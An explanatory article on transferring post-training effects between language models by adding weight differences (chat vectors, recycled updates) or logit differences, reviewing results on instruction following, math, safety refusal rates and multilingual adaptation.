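# Transferring post-training effects between language models through weight and logit differences

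## Post-training as a difference between two models

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Developers first pretrain it to continue ordinary text, mostly from the web, and then post-train it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Because post-training alters an existing model, anyone with copies from before and after can isolate the change by subtracting the earlier copy from the later one. Since about 2021, researchers have been adding such differences to other models that never had that training, and those models have often picked up much of the behavior.

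Most people try this because it takes little compute, but it also bears on what kind of change post-training makes. Post-training might be a small, separable addition that leaves the pretrained model mostly unchanged. Or the transfer might work only because the two models are closely related, in which case its success is much weaker evidence about post-training in general.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

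According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a base version of Meta's Llama 2 that received a list of hateful remarks about disabled people and wrote another one. On a benchmark of such prompts, the largest base version, with 70 billion parameters, produced toxic text 67% of the time, compared with 0% for Meta's post-trained chat version of the same model.

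Post-training today usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to example prompts. Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these choices and then train the language model to write answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

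Both forms of preference training maximize the same objective, the average reward minus a penalty that keeps the new model's behavior near the starting model's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, multiplied by a coefficient β that sets the penalty's strength.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, such as the result of a math problem or code that must pass a test. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, introduced this stage under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, summarizes the three stages by saying that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference training teaches taste and checkable rewards teach judgment.

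Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented the whole sequence for an open 32-billion-parameter model in *Olmo 3* and released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage. Pretraining on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), together with some shorter follow-up phases, took roughly 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Post-training took about 9 days. The team later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make version 3.1.

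The training stages changed the model's scores by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, was 83.9 after supervised fine-tuning, fell to 80.6 after DPO, and rose to 89.0 after reinforcement learning and 93.8 after the extended run. Its safety score rose only slightly over the first three stages, from 64.8 to 65.3 to 68.8, and then rose to 83.6 in the extended run. The difference between two checkpoints therefore depends a good deal on which two are compared.

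A base model can also have learned some of what makes a model an assistant before post-training begins. Ettinger and colleagues ended their base model's training with a further 100 billion tokens that deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, to prepare it for post-training. Subtracting that base model from the final one leaves out the effects of this preparation, because both models contain them.

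### The difference in weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Write them down in a fixed order and they form one long vector, θ, with as many entries as the model has parameters: 32 billion, for the Olmo model above. Training moves θ from one point to another in a space with that many dimensions. Take a source pair, meaning a model before post-training (θ⁻) and the same model after it (θ⁺). The weight difference is

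Δθ = θ⁺ − θ⁻

with the subtraction done parameter by parameter. To apply it to a recipient with weights θ, add it in, scaled by a number λ:

θ′ = θ + λ(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

If the recipient is the source pair's own starting model and λ is 1, the sum is just the post-trained model. The operation is informative when λ has another value or the recipient is a different model. Papers call Δθ a task vector, a diff vector or, when the pair is a chat model and its base, a chat vector.

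In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) used this subtraction as a general way to edit models. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that classifies images, separately on eight tasks, including reading traffic signs and recognizing land use in satellite photographs. Adding two of the vectors obtained by subtraction to the original CLIP produced a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models. Adding all eight vectors kept 91.2%. Vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other, and the researchers speculated that this was why they interfered so little.

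They also combined vectors by analogy. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labeled Yelp data, they took the vector for sentiment in Amazon reviews, added the vector for language modeling on Yelp text, and subtracted the vector for language modeling on Amazon text. A mid-sized text model reached 93.0% this way, compared with 92.3% from the Amazon training alone and 93.4% from training on labeled Yelp reviews. The gain is small, but this is an early example of using a difference to approximate the effect of training that was never run.

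Their experiment closest to alignment subtracted a weight difference to reduce an unwanted behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted the resulting weight difference from the original model. Toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Two controls make the result more convincing. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the weight change mattered. Training the model directly away from the toxic comments eliminated toxic output but raised perplexity above ten billion, meaning the model could no longer produce coherent text.

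All of these experiments, though, used models trained from the same pretrained starting point, which Ilharco and colleagues named as a limitation. They also named a stricter limitation, that every model in the sum must have the same architecture, with the same number of parameters in the same arrangement, because the arithmetic is done entry by entry.

In practice, this requirement rules out many combinations of models. In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025) wanted to give a Japanese model the reasoning skill of an English one, and found only one trio of base, reasoning and Japanese models that shared an architecture, all from the Qwen family. On a translated 30-question mathematics exam, the Japanese model originally got 4 answers right and the reasoning model got 9. The modified Japanese model got 6 right with λ at 0.25, 7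 at 0.5 and 10 at 1. These numbers are rough because the researchers ran the exam only once and accepted any response that contained the right answer somewhere.

A weight difference from one model can be added to any other model whose weights have the same shapes, but the addition may not be useful. If the two models were trained independently, a given weight in one may not have the same function as the corresponding weight in the other.

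### The difference in logits

The second kind of difference leaves the weights alone and works on what comes out of the model. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax exponentiates logits, so adding to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to the other tokens. Raising the logit by 1 multiplies this relative probability by about 2.7.

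For a given context, the logit difference is z⁺ − z⁻, the post-trained model's scores minus the starting model's. Adding it to the recipient's scores z, with a strength α, gives new probabilities:

P′ = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

which is the same as multiplying the recipient's probability for each token by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling so that everything sums to one. Suppose the recipient gives "The" a probability of 40% as the first word of a reply and "Sure" 10%. Suppose also that post-training made "Sure" four times as likely in the source pair and halved "The". With α = 1 the products are 0.4 for "Sure" and 0.2 for "The", so "Sure" is now twice as likely as its rival. (The logarithm of P⁺/P⁻ also has a reading as an implicit reward, which follows from the mathematics of DPO.)

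A weight difference is a fixed list of numbers. It is added to the recipient's weights once, and the resulting model takes no more compute to run than before. A logit difference depends on the text so far, so the source pair has to run alongside the recipient for every token. However, this method doesn't require access to the recipient's weights, and the source pair can be far smaller than the recipient. All three models must share a vocabulary, so that entry 500 refers to the same token in each, but they need not belong to the same family, as Liu and colleagues pointed out in the proxy paper. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes a way to convert token-based models to predict single bytes while keeping the same distribution over text, which lets post-training move between models with different vocabularies.

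The formula comes from *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021). Instead of comparing a model before and after post-training, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (the "expert") and another on toxic ones (the "anti-expert"), and used the difference, with α = 2, to steer GPT-2 Large. They drew 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Plain GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts, while the steered model did so for about 13%. Much smaller experts gave a similar toxicity rate (12%), but the text became less fluent. The rate was still 46% with the non-toxic expert by itself, so most of the effect seems to have come from the contrast with the toxic model.

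One variant matches the subtraction in task arithmetic almost exactly. It uses the original GPT-2 as the expert, so the formula removes the change that toxic fine-tuning made. The toxicity rate was 19%, but fluency fell more. The same group also steered a GPT-3 model through OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and cut the rate from 52% to 11%. All these figures come from an automatic toxicity classifier of doubtful accuracy. Human raters also found the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's, but the effect was smaller. They judged it less toxic only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic.

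*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used the same subtraction without fine-tuning. It subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from those of a large model in the same family and searched for text that scored high on the result. Small models produce repetitive and off-topic text more often than large ones do, so the subtraction penalizes such text. Human judges preferred the resulting text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from a standard sampling method.

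The work also showed that such differences can favor tokens that both models consider very unlikely. In one example, the large model gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, but the token had the highest contrast score by a wide margin because the small model gave it a probability tens of thousands of times lower. Li and colleagues fixed this by ignoring every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. When the difference is added to a recipient model's logits, those logits partly offset the boost to such tokens. DExperts also removed the recipient's unlikely tokens before adding the difference.

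Contrastive decoding also suggests a second way to interpret a transfer. As the proxy-tuning paper notes, when α = 1 the sum z + (z⁺ − z⁻) equals z⁺ + (z − z⁻), so moving a small model's post-training to a large model is equivalent to moving the benefit of size to a small post-trained model. The same regrouping works for weights when λ = 1. Adding an English model's reasoning training to a Japanese model is equivalent to adding whatever made that model Japanese to the English reasoning model. A good result is therefore evidence that the two changes can be combined in one model, but it does not show that post-training, rather than the other change, is the detachable part.

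### Measuring how much moves across

Most of the experiments compare three scores: the recipient's before the transfer, its score afterwards, and the score of the same recipient after someone has post-trained it directly. The usual summary is the gap closed:

gap closed = (after transfer − before) / (after direct post-training − before)

On a set of arithmetic word problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 9.6% and Meta's chat version of it scored 51.8%. Adding the logit difference from a pair of 7-billion-parameter models raised the base model's score to 32.0%, closing 53% of the gap (22.4 of 42.2 percentage points).

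The ratio can exceed 100% or fall below zero. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, added the post-training weight difference from Llama 3.0 to the base model of Llama 3.1. The recipient's IFEval score rose from 36.4 to 83.3, compared with 80.5 for Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1, a ratio of 106%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.8 to 65.1, while direct post-training raised it to 72.9, so the ratio is negative.

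A transfer can succeed even when the ratio is low. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Lin and colleagues' recipient rose from 19.3 to 29.9. Direct post-training reaches 50.3, so the transfer closed only 34% of the gap. But the difference came from a post-trained Llama 3.0 that scores only 28.8, so the recipient had already overtaken its source. The rest of the gap reflects the newer model's better post-training recipe, which a difference taken from the older model could not contain.

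## Adding a chat vector to a model trained on another language or domain

A weight difference can also be added to a recipient model that someone has trained further on new material. Language is the best-studied case. Most open models learn mainly from English, so groups working in other languages often take an English-centered base model and continue pretraining it on text in their own language. The result is still a base model, and turning it into an assistant normally takes instruction data and human preference judgments in a language where both are scarce. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed reusing the post-training of an English chat model instead.

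### From English to Traditional Chinese

"Chat Vector" continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from news, Wikipedia, government reports and similar sources. Separately, it subtracted the weights of the original base model from those of Llama 2-chat to get the chat vector. It then added this vector to the Chinese model at full strength (λ = 1), which required no further training and no Chinese instruction data.

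For comparison, they fine-tuned the Chinese model on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers written by GPT-4, plus some translation and summarization examples. A third model got this fine-tuning and then the chat vector. A fourth started from Llama 2-chat and went through the same Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning.

GPT-4 graded each model's answers to the 80 translated questions of the Vicuna benchmark from 0 to 10, with GPT-4's own answer counting as a 10. The safety tests used 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories and another 1,000 role-play prompts meant to get around refusals.

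| Model | GPT-4 score | Unsafe replies: insults | Unsafe replies: crime | Unsafe replies: role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining + vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% | 23.0% |
| Chinese pretraining + fine-tuning | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% | 46.6% |
| Chinese pretraining + fine-tuning + vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2-chat + Chinese pretraining + fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% | 31.3% |

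The chat vector alone scored higher than fine-tuning alone, and combining the two scored highest. The effect on safety was larger, with the vector cutting the fine-tuned model's unsafe replies in the insult category from 66.0% to 7.5%. It helped less with role play, where the combined model still gave unsafe replies about a third of the time.

The last row is a useful comparison because it combines the same components in a different order. Llama 2-chat already had Meta's post-training, and further training on Chinese seems to have removed some of its effects. In one test conversation, a user asked the model to remember the phrase "lightning bolt." The model that began as Llama 2-chat failed to recall it, while the model with the chat vector succeeded, even though the Chinese fine-tuning data contained only single-exchange conversations.

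Adding the vector also helped preserve the recipient's English. At 7 billion parameters, the model fine-tuned on Chinese scored 1.64 on the English questions, compared with 7.91 for Llama 2-chat. The model with the vector scored 7.04 in English and slightly more than the fine-tuned one in Chinese (6.58 against 6.33). Huang and colleagues also concluded that the vector did not erase knowledge, but the evidence for this is weak because all their models scored 26% or 27% on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would score about 25%.

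The method also worked with other chat vectors and in Korean. Using two chat vectors from other groups' versions of Llama 2, the Chinese model scored 6.85 with one and 7.28 with the other. A Korean model scored 6.08 with Meta's vector, compared with 4.15 for one with ordinary fine-tuning.

These results show that a borrowed vector can beat a fairly modest round of supervised fine-tuning, but not that it matches full preference training in Chinese. Huang and colleagues could not build that baseline because Meta's preference data was not available. They also relied mainly on automatic grading. The vector did not always beat supervised fine-tuning either. On Chinese-LLaMA, a recipient from a different group, the vector alone scored 7.07, compared with 7.58 for fine-tuning alone.

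### Answers in the wrong language

Chinese-LLaMA also exposed the method's main failure, which is answering in the wrong language. With the full vector, it answered only 65.0% of the benchmark questions and 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese. The vector appears to transfer a tendency to answer in English along with helpfulness, and that tendency was strongest when the model had reason to refuse. The model's unsafe rate for insults was just 2.5%, but a Chinese speaker would often have received the safe reply in English.

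The obvious remedy is to add less of the vector. Halving it had very different effects on two versions of Chinese-LLaMA:

| Recipient | Share of vector added | Safety replies in Chinese | GPT-4 score | Unsafe replies: insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on Chinese | full | 20.9% | 7.07 | 2.5% |
| Pretrained on Chinese | half | 99.9% | 4.61 | 47.5% |
| Also fine-tuned | none | 100% | 7.58 | 5.0% |
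| Also fine-tuned | full | 48.1% | 7.86 | 2.0% |
| Also fine-tuned | half | 100% | 7.89 | 1.5% |

Adding only half the vector restored the language in both cases. But half was too little for the recipient with no fine-tuning, because the vector was its only source of assistant behavior. The fine-tuned recipient lost almost nothing, because it could already follow instructions in Chinese. Some fine-tuning in the target language therefore makes it possible to add less of the vector, with less risk to the output language. However, the fine-tuned recipient was also fairly safe to begin with, so the vector had less to add.

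Models vary widely in how much they revert to English after a chat vector is added. Huang and colleagues' own Chinese model, with the full vector and no fine-tuning, answered 62.6% of safety prompts in Chinese, while the Korean model answered every benchmark question in Korean. Huang and colleagues left the reasons for this variation to future research.

Another obstacle is the vocabulary. A model's embedding layer and its output layer, which computes the logits, each hold one row of numbers per token. Developers who adapt a model to a new script often add tokens for it, which makes these two layers larger than those in the source pair. The chat vector then has too few rows to be added to them directly.

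Huang and colleagues had this problem with Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model based on Mistral 7B. They left both layers that translate between tokens and numbers unchanged and added the rest of Mistral's chat vector, scaled by half. The resulting model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own instruction-tuned version. In this case, at least, the chat vector was useful without any change to those layers.

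### Later work on Estonian and other languages

By 2026, developers were using the chat vector as one step in a longer process. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to Estonian. They continued pretraining for about 48 billion tokens on a mixture of Estonian, English, code, mathematics and instructions, then fine-tuned the model on 766,000 instruction–response pairs and ran DPO on English preference data. After DPO, they added Meta's chat vector at half strength, leaving out the embedding layer.

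| Model | Estonian average | English average |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 51.0 | 68.8 |
| EstLLM before the vector | 57.6 | 63.3 |
| EstLLM after the vector | 63.9 | 66.5 |

Meta's post-training unsurprisingly helped with English. The model's score on following precise instructions rose from 75.3 to 81.7, and its score on grade-school math rose from 72.0 to 77.3, both about the level of Meta's own model. But its score on a test of truthfulness stayed at about 36, compared with 52.4 for Meta's model.

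The Estonian gain is harder to explain, because Meta's model was worse at Estonian than the recipient. On questions from national exams, Meta's model scored 50.0 and the recipient 50.9, yet the combination scored 63.3. Dorkin and colleagues tentatively suggest that the vector contains language-independent patterns of instruction-following and reasoning that complement the recipient's Estonian.

Their own results fit a slightly different explanation, that the vector helped the model use Estonian it already knew. On a test of Estonian declension, the model scored 61.9 after continued pretraining, fell to 51.9 after the team's post-training, and recovered to 57.8 with the vector. The first score was measured differently from the other two, so the comparison is loose.

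Estonian-speaking annotators comparing two-turn conversations also significantly preferred the model with the vector on every criterion, including grammar and correctness. On a public site where users typed their own prompts, however, the two versions were nearly tied, with ratings of 1384 and 1376.

The vector did not make up for poor continued pretraining. Dorkin and colleagues trained another version on only Estonian text during continued pretraining. Even with the vector, it averaged 51.0 in Estonian and 45.2 in English. This version also saw fewer tokens in total, so the lack of English, code and math may not fully explain its scores. In *DIPLomA*, Antero, Corral and Saralegi (2025) also kept some English in the mixture when they adapted models to Basque, Welsh and Swahili before adding the post-training difference. They reported average relative improvements over strong baselines of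 50 points in Basque, 63 in Welsh and 51 in Swahili.

The gains reported in *DIPLomA* included safety, which Dorkin and colleagues did not test. They warn against assuming that their Estonian model inherited the safety behavior of Meta's model, since such behavior may transfer unevenly to smaller languages.

Some developers average the weights of two finished models instead of adding a difference. *Soro* (2026), which describes a chatbot for Tajik, reports the best results from combining about 80% of the chatbot's own instruction-tuned weights with 20% of the weights of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3. If Tajik training moved a shared base model by t and Google's post-training moved it by c, the average is the base plus 0.8t + 0.2c. Averaging therefore removes a fifth of the change from Tajik training, which adding a chat vector would keep in full.

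Zhou, Li and colleagues argue in *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs* that merging a language-adapted model with its instruction-tuned counterpart generally involves this kind of trade-off, in which protecting the original abilities weakens the new language, and vice versa. They instead convert the model into a mixture of experts, a network that contains several versions of some layers and uses only a few of them for each token. The Estonian results suggest that the trade-off is not inevitable, since one addition raised the averages in both languages.

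Adding a vector can also transfer the effects of reasoning training between languages. Oguchi and colleagues took their vector from s1-32B, which had learned to reason from only 1,000 worked examples, and added it to a Japanese model. This improved the model's results on the Japanese version of the mathematics exam and raised its score on the English original from 7 correct answers out of 30 to 16, compared with 14 for s1-32B itself.

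This experiment could not detect the reversion to English that Huang and colleagues found, because its loose grading accepted any answer with the right number, even one in English.

### Training the base model and moving the update

The same arithmetic can add knowledge of a subject to an assistant. Fine-tuning the assistant directly can damage its post-training, and most of the available text consists of ordinary documents, without instructions or model answers. An alternative is to train the base model on the new material and combine the two changes:

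θ_new = θ_base + Δ_domain + Δ_chat

The chat vector and the weight change from language or domain training can be added in either order, so the methods below differ mainly in how they scale the two changes and how they do the language or domain training.

In *RE-Adapt*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) trained base models on news articles from 2020, with no questions or answers. They then added the weight change from this training and the chat vector to the base model, each at half strength, and tested the models with questions about the news. The score measured how much of the reference answer appeared in the response. Llama 3's instruction-tuned model scored 33 before new training and 38 after direct training on the articles, while the combined model scored 46. For Mistral and Gemma, the combined model beat direct training by only one or two points.

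On unrelated questions, direct training lowered Llama 3's score from 46 to 39, while the combined model scored 52. Training on news articles is unlikely to have caused that gain. Fleshman and Van Durme attribute it to the weaker post-training, because scaling down Llama 3's post-training improved these answers even without new training. Their results therefore don't separate the benefit of training the base model from the benefit of halving the chat vector. They tested only question answering, so they may have missed ways that halving the vector harms the model.

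Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, kept both changes at full strength. Their argument for why this should work begins with how close the two models are. They measured the gap as

σ = Σ|W_base − W_instruct| / (Σ|W_base| + Σ|W_instruct|)

which is 0 for identical weights. For Llama 3.1 8B it averaged 0.016. This is suggestive, but the same small gap separates a model that continues text from one that follows instructions, so a small change in weights can still be a large change in behavior. (Whether an update fits also depends on the ancestry the models share.)

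In tests on 19 benchmarks, training seven Qwen and Llama chat models directly on 2,000 general examples left four of them worse than before. Training each model's base version instead and adding the resulting weight update to the chat model improved all seven, by 0.5 to 1.4 points on average. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 averaged 68.0 before training, 65.7 after direct training, and 69.4 with the update from its base model.

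Wu and colleagues think that existing post-training interferes with new learning. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the instruction-tuned version started with 22.6% higher error on the new data than the base, and its first updates were more than three times as large. Its error was still slightly higher at the end. The method also worked for preference training. Running DPO directly on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 1,000 math examples lowered its average from 54.77 to 54.62, while running DPO on the base and adding the update to the instruction-tuned model gave 55.39.

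A later comparison was less favorable. Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, trained models on 2,000 math solutions and averaged their accuracy over five math benchmarks:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched instruction-tuned model | 16.8 | 41.3 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 8.9 | 21.2 |
| RE-Adapt | 10.3 | 37.5 |
| Shadow-FT | 18.0 | 38.0 |
| GIFT | 22.0 | 42.9 |

RE-Adapt probably did poorly on Llama because it halved the post-training, which matters more for solving math problems than for recalling facts. Shadow-FT did much better than direct fine-tuning, but it still made Qwen2.5 worse at all six sizes that Ruan and colleagues tried, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues had found a half-point gain for the largest of these models, using different training data and a broader set of tests. Transferring the update evidently does not guarantee an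 improvement when the recipient is already strong at the task.

GIFT also trains the base model and transfers the update at full strength, but it weights the training loss for each token in a solution by the probability that the instruction-tuned model assigns to that token. A token with a probability of 90% therefore gets 18 times the weight of one with 5%. In one analysis, tokens to which the instruction-tuned model assigned low probability supplied 79.7% of the total loss in ordinary training, compared with 29.6% under GIFT.

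The resulting update did little harm to Llama's other abilities. Its score for following precise instructions was 73.8 before the transfer, 73.6 with Shadow-FT and 74.7 with GIFT. None of these comparisons measured whether the model still refused the requests it had refused before.

A further test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 suggests why the weighting helps. When Ruan and colleagues weighted tokens by the base model's probabilities, the score was 41.0, compared with 38.0 for Shadow-FT and 41.3 for the untouched model. Using the instruction-tuned model's probabilities, as GIFT does, raised it to 42.9. About three fifths of GIFT's advantage over Shadow-FT therefore came from giving surprising tokens less weight, which mostly prevented damage. The rest came from using the instruction-tuned model's probabilities.

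## Moving a fine-tuning update between releases of a model

Each new release of a base model normally needs its own post-training, and everyone who fine-tuned the old release has to repeat their fine-tuning. Consecutive releases often share an architecture, though, so it is possible to add the old weight difference to the new base and skip the training.

Lin and colleagues call this recycling. They also tested the opposite direction, backporting, which adds a newer release's update to an older base. Backporting is useful to a group that has already adapted the older base to, say, its own language and wants better post-training without starting over. Both directions assume that fine-tuning changes the two releases in nearly the same way:

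θ⁺_old − θ⁻_old ≈ θ⁺_new − θ⁻_new

If this holds, adding either difference to the other base model gives roughly the model that fine-tuning that base directly would have produced. Lin and colleagues expect it to hold when both releases are trained with the same or similar data and procedures.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, proposed the same method and compared the directions of several updates. They found that Meta's post-training moved Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1 in noticeably similar directions, and attributed this to shared data. But Meta's update to Llama 3.1 was nearly at right angles to the update another developer made by training the same base on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The direction of an update therefore depends heavily on what the model learns in training, even with the same base.

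### Swapping updates between Llama 3.0 and 3.1

Lin and colleagues swapped Meta's fine-tuning updates between the 8-billion-parameter models of the two releases. In the table, rows with the same version number in both columns are Meta's own Instruct models. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Base | Update | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | MMLU | GPQA |
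|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | none | 55.6 | 17.3 | 34.5 | 66.7 | 22.3 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 76.6 | 64.9 | 31.5 |
| 3.0 | 3.1 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 76.6 | 70.0 | 25.9 |
| 3.1 | none | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.4 | 66.8 | 21.9 |
| 3.1 | 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 83.3 | 65.1 | 32.6 |
| 3.1 | 3.1 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 | 72.9 | 31.3 |

The two directions differ most on MATH. Recycling closed only a third of the gap to Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, while backporting raised Llama 3.0 to 44.7, far above the 28.8 of Llama 3.0 Instruct. The two bases score almost the same. Replacing the old base with the new one adds 1.1 points with the 3.0 update and 5.6 with the 3.1 update. Replacing the old update with the new one adds 15.9 points on the old base and 20.4 on the new. The update therefore accounts for 74% of the 21.5-point improvement between the two Instruct models if it is replaced first, and 95% if the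 base is replaced first.

Meta evidently made most of this improvement in post-training. The new post-training may have taught new mathematics or drawn out skill that both base models already had. These scores can't show which, and the answer matters for whether post-training is modular.

Instruction following shows the reverse pattern. The 3.0 update scores 76.6 on IFEval with its own base and 83.3 with the newer base. Switching to the 3.1 update does not raise the score on the older base and lowers it by 2.8 points on the newer one. So the improvement between releases seems to have come from the newer base, even though neither base follows instructions well without post-training.

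The backported model did clearly worse than Llama 3.0's own Instruct version on GPQA, scoring 25.9, about what guessing would give, compared with 31.5. It matched or beat the Instruct version on the other tests.

Lin and colleagues also backported updates from Tulu 3, whose developers had post-trained Llama 3.1 and released a checkpoint after each stage. Llama 3.0 scored 71.8 on GSM8K with the update from supervised fine-tuning alone, 81.1 with DPO included, and 85.1 with reinforcement learning as well. The original checkpoints scored 76.2, 84.1 and 87.9. On MATH, the transferred versions scored four to six points below the originals. The updates that included later stages of post-training therefore transferred about as well as the update from supervised fine-tuning alone.

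Fine-tuning updates can also transfer coding ability. In the published version of their paper, Lin and colleagues report that applying Llama 3.0's fine-tuning update to Llama 3.1 raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, by 15.7 points.

### Comparing the result with the old assistant

Cao and colleagues, all at Meta, ran the recycling experiment separately, and at two sizes. They found the same pattern at 8 billion parameters, where the recycled model scored 28.9 on MATH against 49.7 for Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct but was slightly ahead on IFEval. At 70 billion, the recycled model was behind on both benchmarks, scoring 49.8 against 66.2 on MATH and 83.9 against 87.7 on IFEval. They report that the larger recycled model reached about 95% of the official model's overall performance.

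That figure is less impressive beside the scores of the old assistant. These are averages over their 12 benchmarks:

| Size | Llama 3.0 Instruct | Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 update | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 58.9 | 59.9 | 66.3 |
| 70B | 76.2 | 75.9 | 80.1 |

At 70 billion parameters, a company could have kept using Llama 3.0 Instruct and done just as well on these tests. Recycling would still make sense if the new base had something the benchmarks don't measure, such as more recent knowledge. But the gap-closed ratio makes recycling look much more useful than it was here, because it compares the recycled model with the new base before post-training. That baseline is also unreliable, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base scored 1.3% on GSM8K, probably because it did not give answers in the expected form. None of the 12 benchmarks tested whether the recycled model still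 refused harmful requests.

Cao and colleagues also tried to predict a recycled model's score by doing the same arithmetic on benchmark results:

predicted score = new base + old assistant − old base

Across more than 500 results at each size, the prediction explained over 99% of the variation in scores, and actual scores were about 98% of predicted ones. However, benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that even rough predictions can correlate highly with actual scores. For example, the formula predicts a score of 32.3 + 66.2 − 40.0 = 58.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval, but the actual score was 72.3.

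A small change to the base model may also affect how well an update transfers. Cao and colleagues wrote a biography of an invented neuroscientist, Dr. Fantasy, and continued pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on it for 125 steps. They then added Meta's 3.1 update. The resulting model correctly answered 76.7% of 60 questions about the biography, while the ordinary Instruct model answered none. But the resulting model's score fell from 67.9 to 56.5 on a function-calling test and from 69.5 to 60.4 on HumanEval, a coding test. Cao and colleagues suggest imperfect transfer, noise in the evaluation or the way they ended the pretraining as possible causes.

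### Recycling specialized updates

Recycling is more useful when the old fine-tuned model can do something that the new release can't. Cao and colleagues took a medical model that another group had built from Llama 3.0 and moved its update to the Llama 3.1 base. On six medical tests, the original medical model averaged 93.0, the recycled one 89.8, and Llama 3.0 Instruct 77.5. The recycled model was much better at following instructions than the original medical model, scoring 75.4 on IFEval against 52.3.

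They also mixed half of the medical update with half of Meta's 3.1 update. This raised the MATH score from 24.4 to 40.8 but lowered the medical average to 84.1, erasing much of the specialist model's advantage.

Lin and colleagues tested language updates. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on about 15,000 to 17,000 examples in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added each resulting difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both models here had already had Meta's post-training, so the difference contained only the language training. The scores are from Global MMLU, a translated knowledge test:

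| Model | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct + update | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

The update improved the new release, Llama 3.1, by 4.7 points in Malagasy and 15.5 in Turkish. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned older model, and adding the update made it slightly worse. These results suggest comparing the old fine-tuned model with the new release on the target task before reusing the update.

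The gains over the old fine-tuned model were smaller, at 1.5 points in Malagasy and none in Turkish. The Malagasy scores are not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Lin and colleagues did not fine-tune Llama 3.1 directly on the same examples, so the table doesn't show how much retraining would have added.

### Moving an update from distillation

The same approach can make smaller models. Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, and developers normally repeat it for every version of the teacher. In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tried distilling only once, on the base model.

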